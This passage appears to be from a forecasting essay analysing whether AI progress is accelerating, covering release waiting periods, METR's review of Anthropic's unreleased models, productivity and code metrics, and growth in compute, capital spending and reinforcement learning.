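| 2.0 | 3.0 | 5 days | 20 days | 30 days |
| 3.0 | 6.0 | 7 days | 30 days | 45 days |

If the new model doubles the speed of research, waiting for it sets research back by half the length of the wait. The setback from one model can approach the full length of the wait only if the old model is almost useless by comparison.

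The lost time also adds up, because every new model triggers another wait. If each model speeds up research by 18%, as in the step from 1.7 to 2.0, fourteen models make research almost ten times as fast, and fourteen waits of 14 days delay the last model by about 29 days in total. This total is correct only if each wait ends before the next model is ready. If research became so fast that new models arrived every week or two, the company would always be working with a model several versions old, and each wait would cause a longer delay.

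Simulations of a very rapid acceleration give totals of a similar size. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the AI Futures Project's latest model and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. They explain that the delays are short because researchers can carry on with a model that is only slightly behind. Lifland estimated the effect on two earlier milestones:

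| Wait, kept up throughout the acceleration | Full automation of AI research | Automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks later | About 4 weeks later |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months later | 3.5 to 5 months later |

These are medians of very wide distributions. Both analyses also rely on the AI Futures Project's modelling, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. Lifland's figures for the longer wait generously assume that it starts in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement. In practice, a company might decide that a small update does not advance the frontier, or class a project as safety work even though it also makes models more capable. Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic makes that distinction itself.

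On these estimates, a 14-day wait that Anthropic kept imposing through a rapid acceleration would matter far more than its six-week pretraining delay, which got the headlines. At the current pace of progress, one 14-day wait sets progress back by less than 0.2 ECI points. It need not delay the release of the model that triggered it, because Anthropic can sell a model to customers while its own capability researchers are still waiting to use it.

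## Checking models that have not been released

When a company holds models back, someone has to examine them to learn whether the company is still improving. METR examined Anthropic's unreleased models from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and estimated that progress had roughly doubled. That estimate is the best public evidence about any laboratory's unreleased models.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff. METR held about 15 interviews with Anthropic staff and saw benchmark scores for internal models, figures on training compute and algorithmic efficiency, headcounts, staff surveys, and records of how much code people merged and how much the company spent on running AI agents. METR took no payment, but it used Anthropic's models for free, mostly to analyse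 the data.

The main result uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR estimates that the scores of Anthropic's models have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. At that rate, the company would make about as much progress in one year as it did in the previous two.

METR's overall judgement is less precise than that interval. It thinks Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, but would not be surprised if the figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. Its staff disagreed. According to thezvi, they had not expected a substantial acceleration, so they were at least not confirming what they already believed.

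### One jump or a faster rate

The released models alone are consistent with a single jump at Claude Mythos Preview and no change in the underlying rate of progress. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7, it reported that Mythos Preview scored about 5.8 AECI points above the trend line through the company's earlier frontier models. That line rose by 13.6 points a year, so Mythos Preview was about five months ahead of the trend. Opus 4.7 came out later but was only about 1 point above the same line.

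To test whether there was only a jump, a forecaster needs models from well after Mythos. The table shows how many points a company would gain after such a jump if its old rate was 15 points a year:

| Months after the jump | Old rate | 1.63 times the old rate | 1.9 times the old rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.5 | 4.1 | 4.8 |
| 4 | 5.0 | 8.2 | 9.5 |
| 6 | 7.5 | 12.2 | 14.3 |

After two months, the scores expected under the old rate and the doubled rate differ by barely 2 points, so an error in a single score could easily hide the difference. After six months, they differ by almost 7 points. Anthropic's unreleased Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4 finished training between July and October, when the two explanations' predictions start to differ clearly. Their scores are too high to be explained by a single jump followed by the old rate.

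They don't rule out a jump. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, had Claude Opus 5.5 redraw METR's chart with several trend lines. A jump at Mythos followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate matched the data quite well. When the faster growth started ten weeks after the early version of Mythos Preview, to give researchers time to make use of the new model, the figure became 1.69. It is hard to choose between this and a steady 1.9 because, as the table shows, the two predictions are only about 2 points apart even after six months.

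A jump also steepens any single straight line fitted through it. Suppose a company releases a model every month, improves at 15 points a year, and gains an extra 5.8 points once, after six months. A line fitted to the first eight months shows progress at 1.7 times the underlying rate, which never changed. The ratio falls to 1.5 after a year and 1.3 after eighteen months. A ratio of 1.7 is therefore weak evidence of a lasting change unless it persists as the company releases more models.

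The estimated acceleration has held up so far. thezvi reports that the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, published in September, put it at 1.5 or more. Anthropic's earlier figure of about 1.7 came from the card for Claude Haiku 5.5, and METR's 1.9 followed. The three figures share an index and most of their data, so they aren't independent, and the Opus figure is only a lower bound. But if the jump explained all of the acceleration, later models should have lowered the estimate.

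dprkay's own guess is that Anthropic was improving at about 1.5 times its old rate for much of 2026 and reached double only recently. That fits the rising estimates, and it fits METR's observation that some growth rates had increased further in recent months. It also requires splitting one year of noisy scores into still shorter periods, which makes it hard to test.

The chart gives some idea of how far Anthropic's internal models were ahead of its public ones. Model 2 and an early version of Model 3 have the same dates as two public models, and dprkay takes each pair to be different versions of the same pretrained model. The scores in each pair differ by only 1.6 to 1.7 points, or about three weeks of progress at the new rate. Model 4 had no public counterpart, and it scored so well that dprkay assumes it belongs to the larger Mythos class. Anthropic's release holds may therefore have hidden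 very little progress in the summer and rather more by October.

### How much depends on a few points

The overall figure of 1.9 doesn't depend heavily on any one model. If seven models were spread evenly over a year and the last scored 3 points too high, correcting it would lower the ratio by only about 0.13. The evidence that growth stayed fast after Mythos is more sensitive to a single score because it covers a shorter period. With four models spread over six months, the same correction would lower the ratio by 0.36, from 1.63 to about 1.3. A forecaster should therefore be fairly confident that Anthropic gained more in the past year than in earlier years, but less confident that it is still gaining at nearly double the earlier rate.

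METR's choices in the analysis affect the result more than the statistical error does. According to Bot Mutiny, reasonable alternatives gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and a ratio of 1.1 would mean hardly any acceleration. The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty within METR's preferred analysis, which divides the data at October 2025. If METR chose that date after seeing the scores, the division could exaggerate the change.

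The estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR offers two explanations. The scores of Anthropic's earlier models may have been too low, which would make its later gains look too large and 1.9 an overestimate. Alternatively, Anthropic may have tuned its models to benchmarks less than other companies did, in which case it could be improving as fast as its own scores imply.

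Anthropic also built the index and ran the tests. A company can make its progress look faster, even unintentionally, through its choice of benchmarks or by training on tasks that resemble those in its index. METR adds that the benchmarks are increasingly saturated, which makes the newest scores less reliable.

Epoch AI's ordinary index, the ECI, provides a partial check. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a comment thread that began in 2024, points out that this index also shows Anthropic's models speeding up by a factor of about two in late 2025, even though it includes no internal models. Epoch AI calculates the index itself, so Anthropic's methods are unlikely to have created the whole effect. But the public scores are sparse and can't show what happened after the last release.

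### Why Anthropic sped up

METR guesses that AI assistance accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%. If progress has gone from 1 to 1.9 times the old rate, 80% of the increase is 0.72, so AI alone would have raised the rate to about 1.7 times the old one. With METR's wider range of 1.3 to 3, the same share gives anything from 1.2 to 2.6. The 80% is a judgement, not the result of an experiment in which some teams worked without AI, and METR calls it substantially uncertain.

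METR was told that the speed-up came mainly from AI helping people with their work. Bot Mutiny reports that Claude could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help, although researchers saw "signs of life". METR thinks that other causes played a large part in late 2025, when the acceleration began.

Hiring may be one of them. Two of the 11 researchers METR quotes mentioned it, one as the biggest factor and the other as one of the two biggest. A third researcher preferred an explanation unrelated to AI, but Anthropic redacted it, so outsiders can't judge how plausible it is.

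nostalgebraist offers a simpler account. OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, but Anthropic's did not. Perhaps Anthropic got the same benefit from large-scale reinforcement learning a year later. In that case AI assistance need not have caused the break, just as nobody credits it with OpenAI's earlier one. A difficulty for this account is that Anthropic had been selling a reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, since February 2025. The late change would have to come from how much reinforcement learning it did, or how well, since the technique itself was no longer new.

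METR can accept part of this, because it already attributes much of the early acceleration to other causes. The main disagreement is about what has kept progress fast in 2026. One possible cause is a late benefit from reinforcement learning, which should run out as that kind of training reaches its limits, and dprkay suspects that reinforcement learning's share of training compute is already too high to double again. Another is AI assistance, which could grow with each new model. METR saw no sign of a bottleneck that would stop progress over the next 12 months, but it changed its mind about the bottlenecks several times as it got more information.

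METR is much more confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. More compute makes better models, so the old trend already includes the improvement that comes from steady growth in compute. Compute would have had to start growing faster to explain a doubling of the rate of improvement. METR had Anthropic's figures for several kinds of training and was confident that this had not happened.

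This doesn't quite settle how Anthropic made Mythos. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, suggested that the company might have used an unusually large amount of compute to train it. Mythos cost about five times as much to use as earlier models, which suggests that it was about five times as large. If so, Anthropic brought forward progress that it could not repeat at the same pace. Todd wrote this when Mythos was the only point far above the trend line, and also thought that it could be a fluke or that Anthropic could be catching up.

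dprkay sees a related puzzle in Opus 4.7. If better algorithms made Mythos Preview so strong, Anthropic should have been able to use them in Opus 4.7 too, unless it trained that model with much less compute. The simplest way to reconcile the two is that METR's finding applies to the growth of compute over the whole period, while a difference in size explains part of the gap between the two models. Anthropic could settle the question by publishing the training compute of each.

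### What Anthropic removed

METR submitted a full report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic could redact any non-public information before publication. Anthropic removed evidence that included key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR could say that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's conclusions depended on the redacted evidence. METR concedes that the public has to rely on its judgement more than would be ideal.

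That makes METR's independence more important than usual. One member of the team had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. METR also acknowledges that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticises redactions. Neither fact suggests that it exaggerated the acceleration. It isn't obvious which finding would have pleased Anthropic, since this one came just before the company's share sale but also while its chief executive was calling for a slower pace.

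Before METR had reached any conclusion, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between capabilities and safety. Those figures matter for judging the later delays because a company that says it has moved effort from capabilities to safety could use them to prove it.

Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish responded on the day of publication. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that AI was speeding up research, though it was hard to say by how much. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing what was driving the speed-up would reveal commercially sensitive information and give others "a roadmap" for going faster.

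The argument is reasonable for training methods but much weaker for results, because a list of benchmark scores reveals little about how Anthropic achieved them. McCandlish promised a further report within weeks, in which Anthropic would analyze its speed and where it stands under its Responsible Scaling Policy, its own rules for handling dangerous capabilities. According to thezvi, Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks Anthropic has already crossed that policy's threshold for "dramatic acceleration". Anthropic's analysis would add little to METR's unless it included some of the numbers that METR had to leave out.

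### Productivity, automation and code

Anthropic's staff report much larger gains than the index shows. According to The Indian Express, staff using the most capable internal model estimated in informal polls and interviews that they were, on average, about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. That was double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. If both figures were right and higher productivity led directly to faster progress, Anthropic's models should be improving far more than twice as fast.

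Most of the difference is probably because people are bad at estimating how long a task would have taken without AI, and because faster work on one task doesn't help much if the project is waiting for something else, such as the result of a training run. METR (2026) had already criticised such evidence when it reviewed the automated research section of Anthropic's February risk report. It found that the staff survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, because the sample was small, the answer options were too coarse and the framing was poor. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

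The survey in that review was meant to show that AI could not yet automate research, whereas the newer polls suggest huge gains. Both have the same weaknesses, so a forecaster who dismissed the survey should not rely on the polls. The increase from roughly 6 to 12 is more informative than either number, provided Anthropic asked similar people the same question.

Records of code avoid the problem of self-reporting but measure something narrower. Anthropic says that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and warns that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, argues that if the new code is as good and as concise as the old, standard economic models all imply that coding agents alone have more than doubled a researcher's output, though others at METR disagree.

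Eight times as much code can mean only twice as much research output. Suppose output is *C*^*s* × *W*^(1 − *s*), where *C* is the amount of code, *W* is all other work and *s* is the weight of code in research. If *s* is one third and other work stays the same, eight times the code gives 8^(1/3) = 2 times the output. If *s* is one half, it gives about 2.8 times. Nobody has measured *s* well, and AI may also write longer code for the same job. Even if output per researcher did double, progress might not be twice as fast, because experiments also need compute.

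Anthropic's R&D Automation Index measures how much of the work Claude leads. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, the company reported a share of 26% in August, up from under 1% in February, all under human supervision. Anthropic's own models made the ratings. If they were right and Claude's leadership freed people entirely from that 26% of the work, the same staff could finish everything in 74% of the time, making research about 1.35 times as fast. Most of the doubling would still have to come from AI helping with work that people lead, which is also what Anthropic's staff told METR.

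None of these measures confirms the 1.9 on its own. They make it more believable because they all rose during the same months, but each could be inflated for its own reason, and Anthropic produced all of them.

### Real research tasks at OpenAI

In September, Ramez Naam's *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* interpreted OpenAI's internal results on real research tasks as flat from January to July 2026. In November, he added newer figures from OpenAI and Google and argued that the gap between forecasts and real work was widening.

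This and METR's finding could both be true, because they concern different companies and because a laboratory can make fast progress on well-specified tasks while its staff notice little change on vague ones. METR acknowledges that possibility, but it also has evidence pointing the other way, since AECI has sometimes grown more slowly than AI's effects in the real world.

Naam's November comparison is with extrapolations of METR's chart and the forecasts in *AI 2027*, a scenario about rapid AI progress. Progress can fall short of those forecasts without slowing down. If real tasks got 50% longer while a forecast had them tripling, the forecast would be wrong, but progress would still be under way. His earlier reading of flat results is better evidence of a stall, but people tend to give better models harder tasks, which can hold the success rate down even as the models improve. To tell whether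 models had stalled or the tasks had become harder, OpenAI would need to rerun a fixed set of its old research tasks on each new model.

Greater use of AI doesn't fill that gap. dprkay reads OpenAI's figures as showing that its heaviest users' spending on AI doubled between 10 July and 15 August, to $7,500 a day for a researcher at the 90th percentile. Researchers presumably found the extra use worthwhile, but the figure measures spending, not the output that Naam's data cover. His evidence is a good reason not to convert Anthropic's AECI gains directly into research output, but it does little to show whether those gains are real.

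### From one laboratory to the field

Anthropic could double its rate of improvement without immediately affecting the frontier. Suppose a rival is 5 points ahead and improves at 14 points a year, while Anthropic speeds up from 14 points a year to 28. The gap shrinks by 14 points a year, so Anthropic catches up after a little over four months. The frontier keeps rising at 14 points a year until then, and at 28 afterwards if Anthropic releases its models.

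This helps explain how the public frontier could still be on its old trend line in September even though METR found that Anthropic had sped up so much. nostalgebraist describes this as a change of leader. OpenAI sped up once and became the frontier, and then Anthropic sped up once and caught up. A forecaster who added Anthropic's acceleration to the one Epoch AI measured in 2024 would be treating similar changes at two companies as two accelerations of the whole field.

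METR's figure of 1.4 for all developers is therefore a better starting point for the field than 1.9, though no outsider has examined OpenAI's or Google's unreleased models in the same way. Those companies also use AI heavily in research, so they might be speeding up for the same reasons as Anthropic, or they might just as well have had most of their acceleration already. METR's result also predates any effect of Anthropic's postponed training run.

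Outsiders could repeat the check if companies made fairly modest disclosures. For each internal model that advances its frontier, a company would need to share the model's score on every benchmark in the index, the uncertainty in those scores, and the dates when training ended and staff first used the model. Epoch AI could then calculate an ordinary ECI score and drop any benchmark that looked saturated or too close to the company's training data. With scores for competing models on the same benchmarks, it could also investigate why METR's estimate falls from 1.9 to 1.4.

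Outsiders would also need each model's training compute, at least relative to the previous model's, to tell a one-time jump from a faster rate of progress. Companies will be more reluctant to share this, but publishing the figures three or six months late would remove much of their commercial value to competitors and still leave them useful for measuring a trend. METR has already asked Anthropic to measure staff productivity with larger samples, finer answer options and indicators that would show a change earlier.

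Publishing regularly would matter more than publishing in detail. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that Anthropic's February risk report also relied heavily on evidence the public could not see, including its internal monitoring for signs of acceleration. If a company publishes such figures only when it chooses, readers cannot tell why an update is missing. A fixed schedule, agreed before anyone knows the results, would make it much harder for the company to leave out a quarter in which progress slowed.

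## Checking compute and the other inputs

A company can keep a finished model secret for months, but it can't easily hide the data centre where it trained the model. Satellite images show data centres being built, chipmakers report their sales, and the companies that pay for most of the construction publish their capital spending every quarter. These inputs often become visible a year or more before the resulting models, so forecasters can check them when releases are late.

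Suppose the best public models haven't improved for five months. If the leading companies' compute stopped growing a year ago, slower progress is a likely reason. If their compute has kept growing at its old rate, they are probably either withholding better models or getting less out of their compute than they used to. Data on inputs can't distinguish between these two explanations, so the forecaster still needs evidence about delays and unreleased models.

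### From capital spending to a finished model

Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, adds up the capital spending of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta. They spent over $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier, and expect to spend $720–740 billion over the whole year. Part of such spending goes on leases and power contracts for future capacity, according to Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026). The rest also takes a long time to turn into a model:

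| Step | Estimated time |
|---|---|
| Building a very large data centre | 1 to 3.6 years |
| Putting newly sold chips to work | 3 to 6 months |
| Training a model | Perhaps 3 to 6 months |
| Releasing it after training | 6 weeks to 6 months |

The building times come from Epoch AI, as reported in GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026). The estimate for chips comes from Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips, took about three months to install new hardware in early 2025 and only weeks by the end of the year. However, chipmakers may record a sale before the buyer receives anything. Training time is the least certain because companies rarely publish it. The release times are for Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-4.

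The last three steps take 7 to 18 months in total, so chips sold in the third quarter of 2026 should affect models released between spring 2027 and early 2028. A data centre begun in that quarter will take at least a year longer to have an effect. Record spending now is therefore not evidence about why a model is currently late. Most of the chips used for the autumn 2026 models were sold between spring 2025 and early 2026, and the world's stock of AI computing power roughly tripled in 2025. A shortage of new chips is therefore unlikely to have held those models back across the whole industry.

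Large sites also open in stages. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* forecast that the first phase of Microsoft's Fairwater site would start operating in March 2026 and the last in September 2027, so anyone who counted the full capacity from the opening day would be a year and a half early.

### How fast the inputs are growing

| Input | Growth per year | Period |
|---|---|---|
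| Training compute of frontier models | 4.8× | Since 2020 |
| Computing capacity of the largest data centre | 3.3× | Since August 2024 |
| Power capacity of the largest data centre | 2.3× | Since mid-2024 |
| Computing power of AI chips sold each quarter | 2.5× | Since 2024 |
| Anthropic's spending on compute | 4× | 2023 to late 2026 |
| OpenAI's spending on compute | 3× | To late 2026 |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 3.5× | Models up to 2025 |

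Epoch AI's *AI scaling* provides the figures for chip sales and company spending, and its *AI data centers* provides those for power. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. In August 2024, the largest data centre had the computing power of about 80,000 H100s, the Nvidia chip usually used as the unit. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of the largest data centre has since doubled every seven months. The largest is now SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

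Training compute is the input closest to capability, and its data are the oldest. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* attributes about a third of the 4.8-fold yearly growth in training compute to longer training runs. But runs have been getting 1.4 times longer each year, which would account for closer to a fifth. Either way, this source of growth is temporary, because companies are unlikely to let a run last much more than a year. Without it, training compute would grow about 2.8- to 3.4-fold a year.

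Epoch AI has only limited data on closed frontier models after early 2025. Closed frontier models released in 2026 appear to have no reliable public estimates of training compute, only guesses based on how many chips a company has.

The chips do at least set a rough ceiling. According to the forum post *Slowdown After 2028*, OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, was due to have 400,000 to 500,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in 2026, each capable of 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations a second. If 450,000 of them ran for 103 days at 40% of full speed, the total would be

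450,000 × 2.5 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 8.9 × 10⁶ seconds ≈ 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP,

which matches the post's estimate of what the site could do. That is about 200 times the post's figure for GPT-4. It doesn't show that OpenAI has trained a model that large.

Algorithmic efficiency is even harder to measure because nobody can observe it directly. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* estimates that multiplying training compute by ten, with the same algorithms, multiplies METR's time horizon by about 2.8. Horizons have grown much faster than added compute alone would imply, and the paper attributes the difference to better algorithms. It infers that algorithmic efficiency increases by a factor of 3.5 each year, with a 95% interval from 1.95 to 37. The interval is so wide partly because the estimate of compute's effect is based on just two families of models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen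 2.5.

### What slower compute growth would do

If training compute grows fivefold in a year and algorithms become three times as efficient, effective compute grows fifteenfold. Capability seems to rise by a similar amount each time effective compute doubles, so the trend depends on the logarithm of effective compute, which in this case grows by ln 15 ≈ 2.71 a year.

If compute growth then falls from 5-fold to 2.5-fold a year, the rate at which chip sales have been growing, effective compute grows 7.5-fold a year and its logarithm rises by ln 7.5 = 2.01. That yearly rise in the logarithm is only 26% smaller than before, even though the growth multiple for compute has halved. If the ECI slowed by the same proportion, progress would fall from 15 points a year to about 11.

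The answer depends on the algorithms:

| Algorithmic improvement | Fall in the growth rate | ECI points a year, from 15 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.95× a year, unaffected by compute | 30% | 10.4 |
| 3× a year, unaffected by compute | 26% | 11.2 |
| 37× a year, unaffected by compute | 13% | 13.0 |
| 3× a year at first, then slowing in step with compute | 43% | 8.5 |

The last row is the most pessimistic because it assumes that algorithmic progress also depends on compute, as *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* does. The first three rows assume that a company can keep finding algorithmic improvements at the old rate with fewer chips than it expected.

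When that paper adds research staff as a second input that keeps growing as before, halving compute growth slows time horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. On that basis, the 43% in the table would become about 39%. METR's own *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) was more optimistic, predicting that limits on compute would slow time horizon growth "somewhat" and that more investment in algorithms would make up part of the loss.

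Capability will follow any of these figures only if each doubling of effective compute keeps producing the same gain. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* tested this on Llama and Qwen models of different sizes, since models in one family use nearly the same algorithms. The time horizon rose with compute in a roughly straight line on logarithmic axes, across four orders of magnitude of compute. The line flattened slightly at the top, but much of the flattening disappeared after a correction for how efficiently each model had used its training data. The paper doesn't present this result as decisive, since the test covered only two families.

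The company must also keep spending the same share of its compute on training, and the other causes of progress must not change. The second condition may not hold, since METR found that Anthropic sped up without faster growth in compute.

A slowdown in compute delays distant milestones more than near ones. If the time horizon's growth rate halves, a milestone that was one year away will take two years, and one that was three years away will take six. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* applied its model to OpenAI's spending forecasts, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. A 50% time horizon of one month would arrive in 2033 instead of 2029, and an 80% horizon of the same length would arrive seven years later than on the current trend. If returns to compute also diminish, as the levelling-off might suggest, the delay for a one-week horizon could be seven years instead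 of two.

Those dates are probably too late, because the paper extrapolated from the seven-month doubling time of 2019–2025 and horizons have grown faster than that since 2024. OpenAI's spending plans may also have changed since 2025. The relationship between compute and delay is more useful than the dates themselves.

A fall from 15 ECI points a year to 11 would be hard to detect from the scores alone. Even with eight record-setting releases over a year, the test described earlier would miss it about one time in four. Chip sales and construction could provide a much earlier warning.

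### Where inputs mislead

GPT-5 set an ECI record in August 2025, although it probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released about five months earlier. A forecaster who looked only at the size of training runs would have expected GPT-5 to score lower than GPT-4.5. OpenAI had found that reinforcement learning on a smaller model could do more than a very large pretraining run. When a company changes its methods like this, compute is a poor guide to how capable its next model will be.

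Final training runs also account for a minority of companies' spending on research compute, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Most of the rest goes to experiments and other development work. A company that raises the final run's share of its compute from 10% to 30% can make that run three times as large without buying more chips. For this reason, Epoch AI expected in 2025 that training compute could keep growing fivefold for another year or two even if companies' total compute grew more slowly. This source of growth is limited, though, because the share can't exceed 100%.

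Growing customer use can instead slow the growth of compute for research and training. Suppose a company's total compute grows fourfold in a year, but the share it uses for research and training falls from 60% to 40% because more people are using its products. Its compute for research and training then grows only 2.7-fold. Companies are under strong pressure to make this shift. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that demand for tokens, the pieces of text that models process, is growing about tenfold a year, while supply is growing three- to fourfold.

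Spending and compute grow at different rates when prices change. Todd notes that the rental price of AI chips rose about 30% in four months in early 2026, after years in which compute became about 30% cheaper annually. If a company quadruples its spending while prices rise 30%, it gets only 3.1 times as much compute.

Counting chips can also understate what a company can do. Epoch AI found that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. This faster growth may help training too, because much of the work in reinforcement learning is running the model on tasks.

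World totals are a poor guide to how much compute the leading companies have. Epoch AI estimates that five of them (OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI laboratories at Google and Meta) together had less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. OpenAI's compute grew about fourfold in each of 2024 and 2025, from the equivalent of 100,000 H100s to 1.7 million. As long as most chips are elsewhere, the leading companies' compute can grow faster than the world total if they take a larger share.

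### Will gains from reinforcement learning run out?

In *How Well Does RL Scale?*, from October 2025, the philosopher Toby Ord makes one of the more specific arguments for a coming slowdown. The paper starts with two charts OpenAI published for o1, its first reasoning model, showing scores on AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students. When o1 could use 100 times as much compute to answer (inference scaling), its score rose from about 20% to 80%. Using 100 times as much compute for reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning compute.

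Part of the reason is that reinforcement learning gives a model little to learn from. In pretraining, the model gets feedback on every word it predicts, while in reinforcement learning it may write thousands of words and get a single score. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025) estimates that this cuts the information available per hour of training by a factor of 1,000 to 1,000,000.

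These poor returns didn't matter at first because reinforcement learning was such a small part of training. If its compute equals a share *r* of pretraining compute, increasing it tenfold multiplies the total by (1 + 10*r*) / (1 + *r*):

| Reinforcement learning as a share of pretraining | Effect of a tenfold increase on total training compute |
|---|---|
| 1% | 1.1× |
| 10% | 1.8× |
| 100% | 5.5× |
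| 1,000% | 9.2× |

A chart from xAI suggested Grok 4 had reached the third row by July 2025. Ord thought other companies were not far behind, and that gains would stop being cheap after one more tenfold increase. Developers would then depend mainly on letting models think for longer, which they would have to pay for every time someone used the model.

The forum post *METR Time Horizons* draws a similar conclusion from the trend. Time horizons grew about tenfold a year in 2024 and 2025, up from about threefold before. The post predicts a return to the earlier rate in 2026 or 2027, when reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of compute. Models would keep what they gained from the faster growth, which the post estimates at about two years of ordinary progress.

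Ord later made a milder forecast in *The scaling sequence discussion thread with Toby Ord*, where he expected "a bit of slowdown" in 2026, though not necessarily much. He thought reinforcement learning compute could still grow about tenfold before it matched pretraining, and tenfold again after that. By his rule, that hundredfold increase would improve performance as much as letting a model use ten times the compute to answer, which is about half of the climb from 20% to 80%. His argument therefore implies a gradual slowdown, which the public scores up to September 2026 don't rule out.

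Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) challenges both parts of the argument. OpenAI had removed the compute figures from its charts, so Ord had to estimate slopes from a few points on an unlabelled axis. Better methods can also change the slope. In one experiment, a newer form of reinforcement learning gained more than twice as much from each tenfold increase in compute as an older one. Doubling the slope would reduce Ord's 10,000-fold increase to a hundredfold one. The experiment shows that large improvements are possible, but it used far less compute than o1 or o3, so it doesn't establish that any company has made them at the frontier.

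Epoch AI's other objection is that high running costs don't last. The cost of reaching a given level of capability falls by very roughly 5 to 10 times a year. In April 2025, o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to score 27% on FrontierMath. By December, GPT-5.2 could reach that score with 5 million, at about a third of the cost. Benchmarks may overstate this decline, since small models trained on the outputs of large ones do especially well on them. The decline also matters more to customers than to anyone tracking the frontier, where models are newest and most expensive.

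Another dispute is whether AI agents' progress already depends on spending more. Ord's *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* asks whether the cost of an hour's worth of work has been rising along with time horizons. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, finds that it has not. At each model's 50% time horizon, the cost of AI relative to a human has stayed about the same. Longer tasks use more compute, but people also charge more for longer jobs. When Redwood limited spending to 1/32 of the human cost, horizons still doubled about every three months.

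Redwood's result is good evidence that the trend so far didn't come mainly from rising spending per task. It doesn't refute Ord's point about training, because models could have become more efficient through the cheap reinforcement learning that he thinks is ending. To settle that, companies would have to publish how much compute they use for reinforcement learning and how much each increase improves their models.

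### Power, memory and money

Physical limits could slow progress even if the training methods keep working. Epoch AI estimates that each tenfold increase in a company's compute adds about a year to the time between planning a project and using the result. A company can buy tens of thousands of chips in about half a year, but a very large data centre or power plant takes two to three years, and a new chip factory takes four to five. At 2025's growth rate, a trillion-dollar cluster would arrive in about 2030, but the longer waits would delay it until about 2035.

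Companies can sometimes build much faster, as xAI did when it finished its first Colossus data centre in 122 days. Epoch AI also acknowledges that the effect could be much smaller than its central estimate. Spending has not yet followed the forecast either. The 2025 analysis put the growth of OpenAI's compute stock at about 2.2 times a year, but Epoch AI's latest figures show OpenAI's compute spending growing threefold and Anthropic's fourfold.

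At the largest sites, computing capacity has grown by a factor of 3.3 a year and power by a factor of 2.3. The difference arises because chips do about 1.4 times as many operations per watt each year, so a power shortage would limit compute a little less than the power figures suggest. Memory may be a tighter constraint. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the main bottlenecks in making AI chips in 2025 were high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor, and the packaging that joins the two. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reports that this memory now accounts for 63% of the cost of chip components, up from 52% in early 2024.

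Construction shows small signs of strain. Microsoft cut its 2026 spending forecast from $175 billion to $170 billion because outside suppliers were late in delivering capacity, according to Fitzgerald. The cut is only 3%, and Microsoft will probably spend the money in 2027 instead.

Money is the other possible limit. Google, Meta and Amazon together had $36.4 billion left after capital spending in the third quarter of 2025. A year later they were $45.2 billion short, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, citing the Financial Times. They must now borrow, sell securities or draw on savings to keep building at this pace. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) uses Anthropic as a test case and concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle. SpaceX, which is outside Fitzgerald's total, plans to spend $278 billion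 on its Colossus data centres in 2027.

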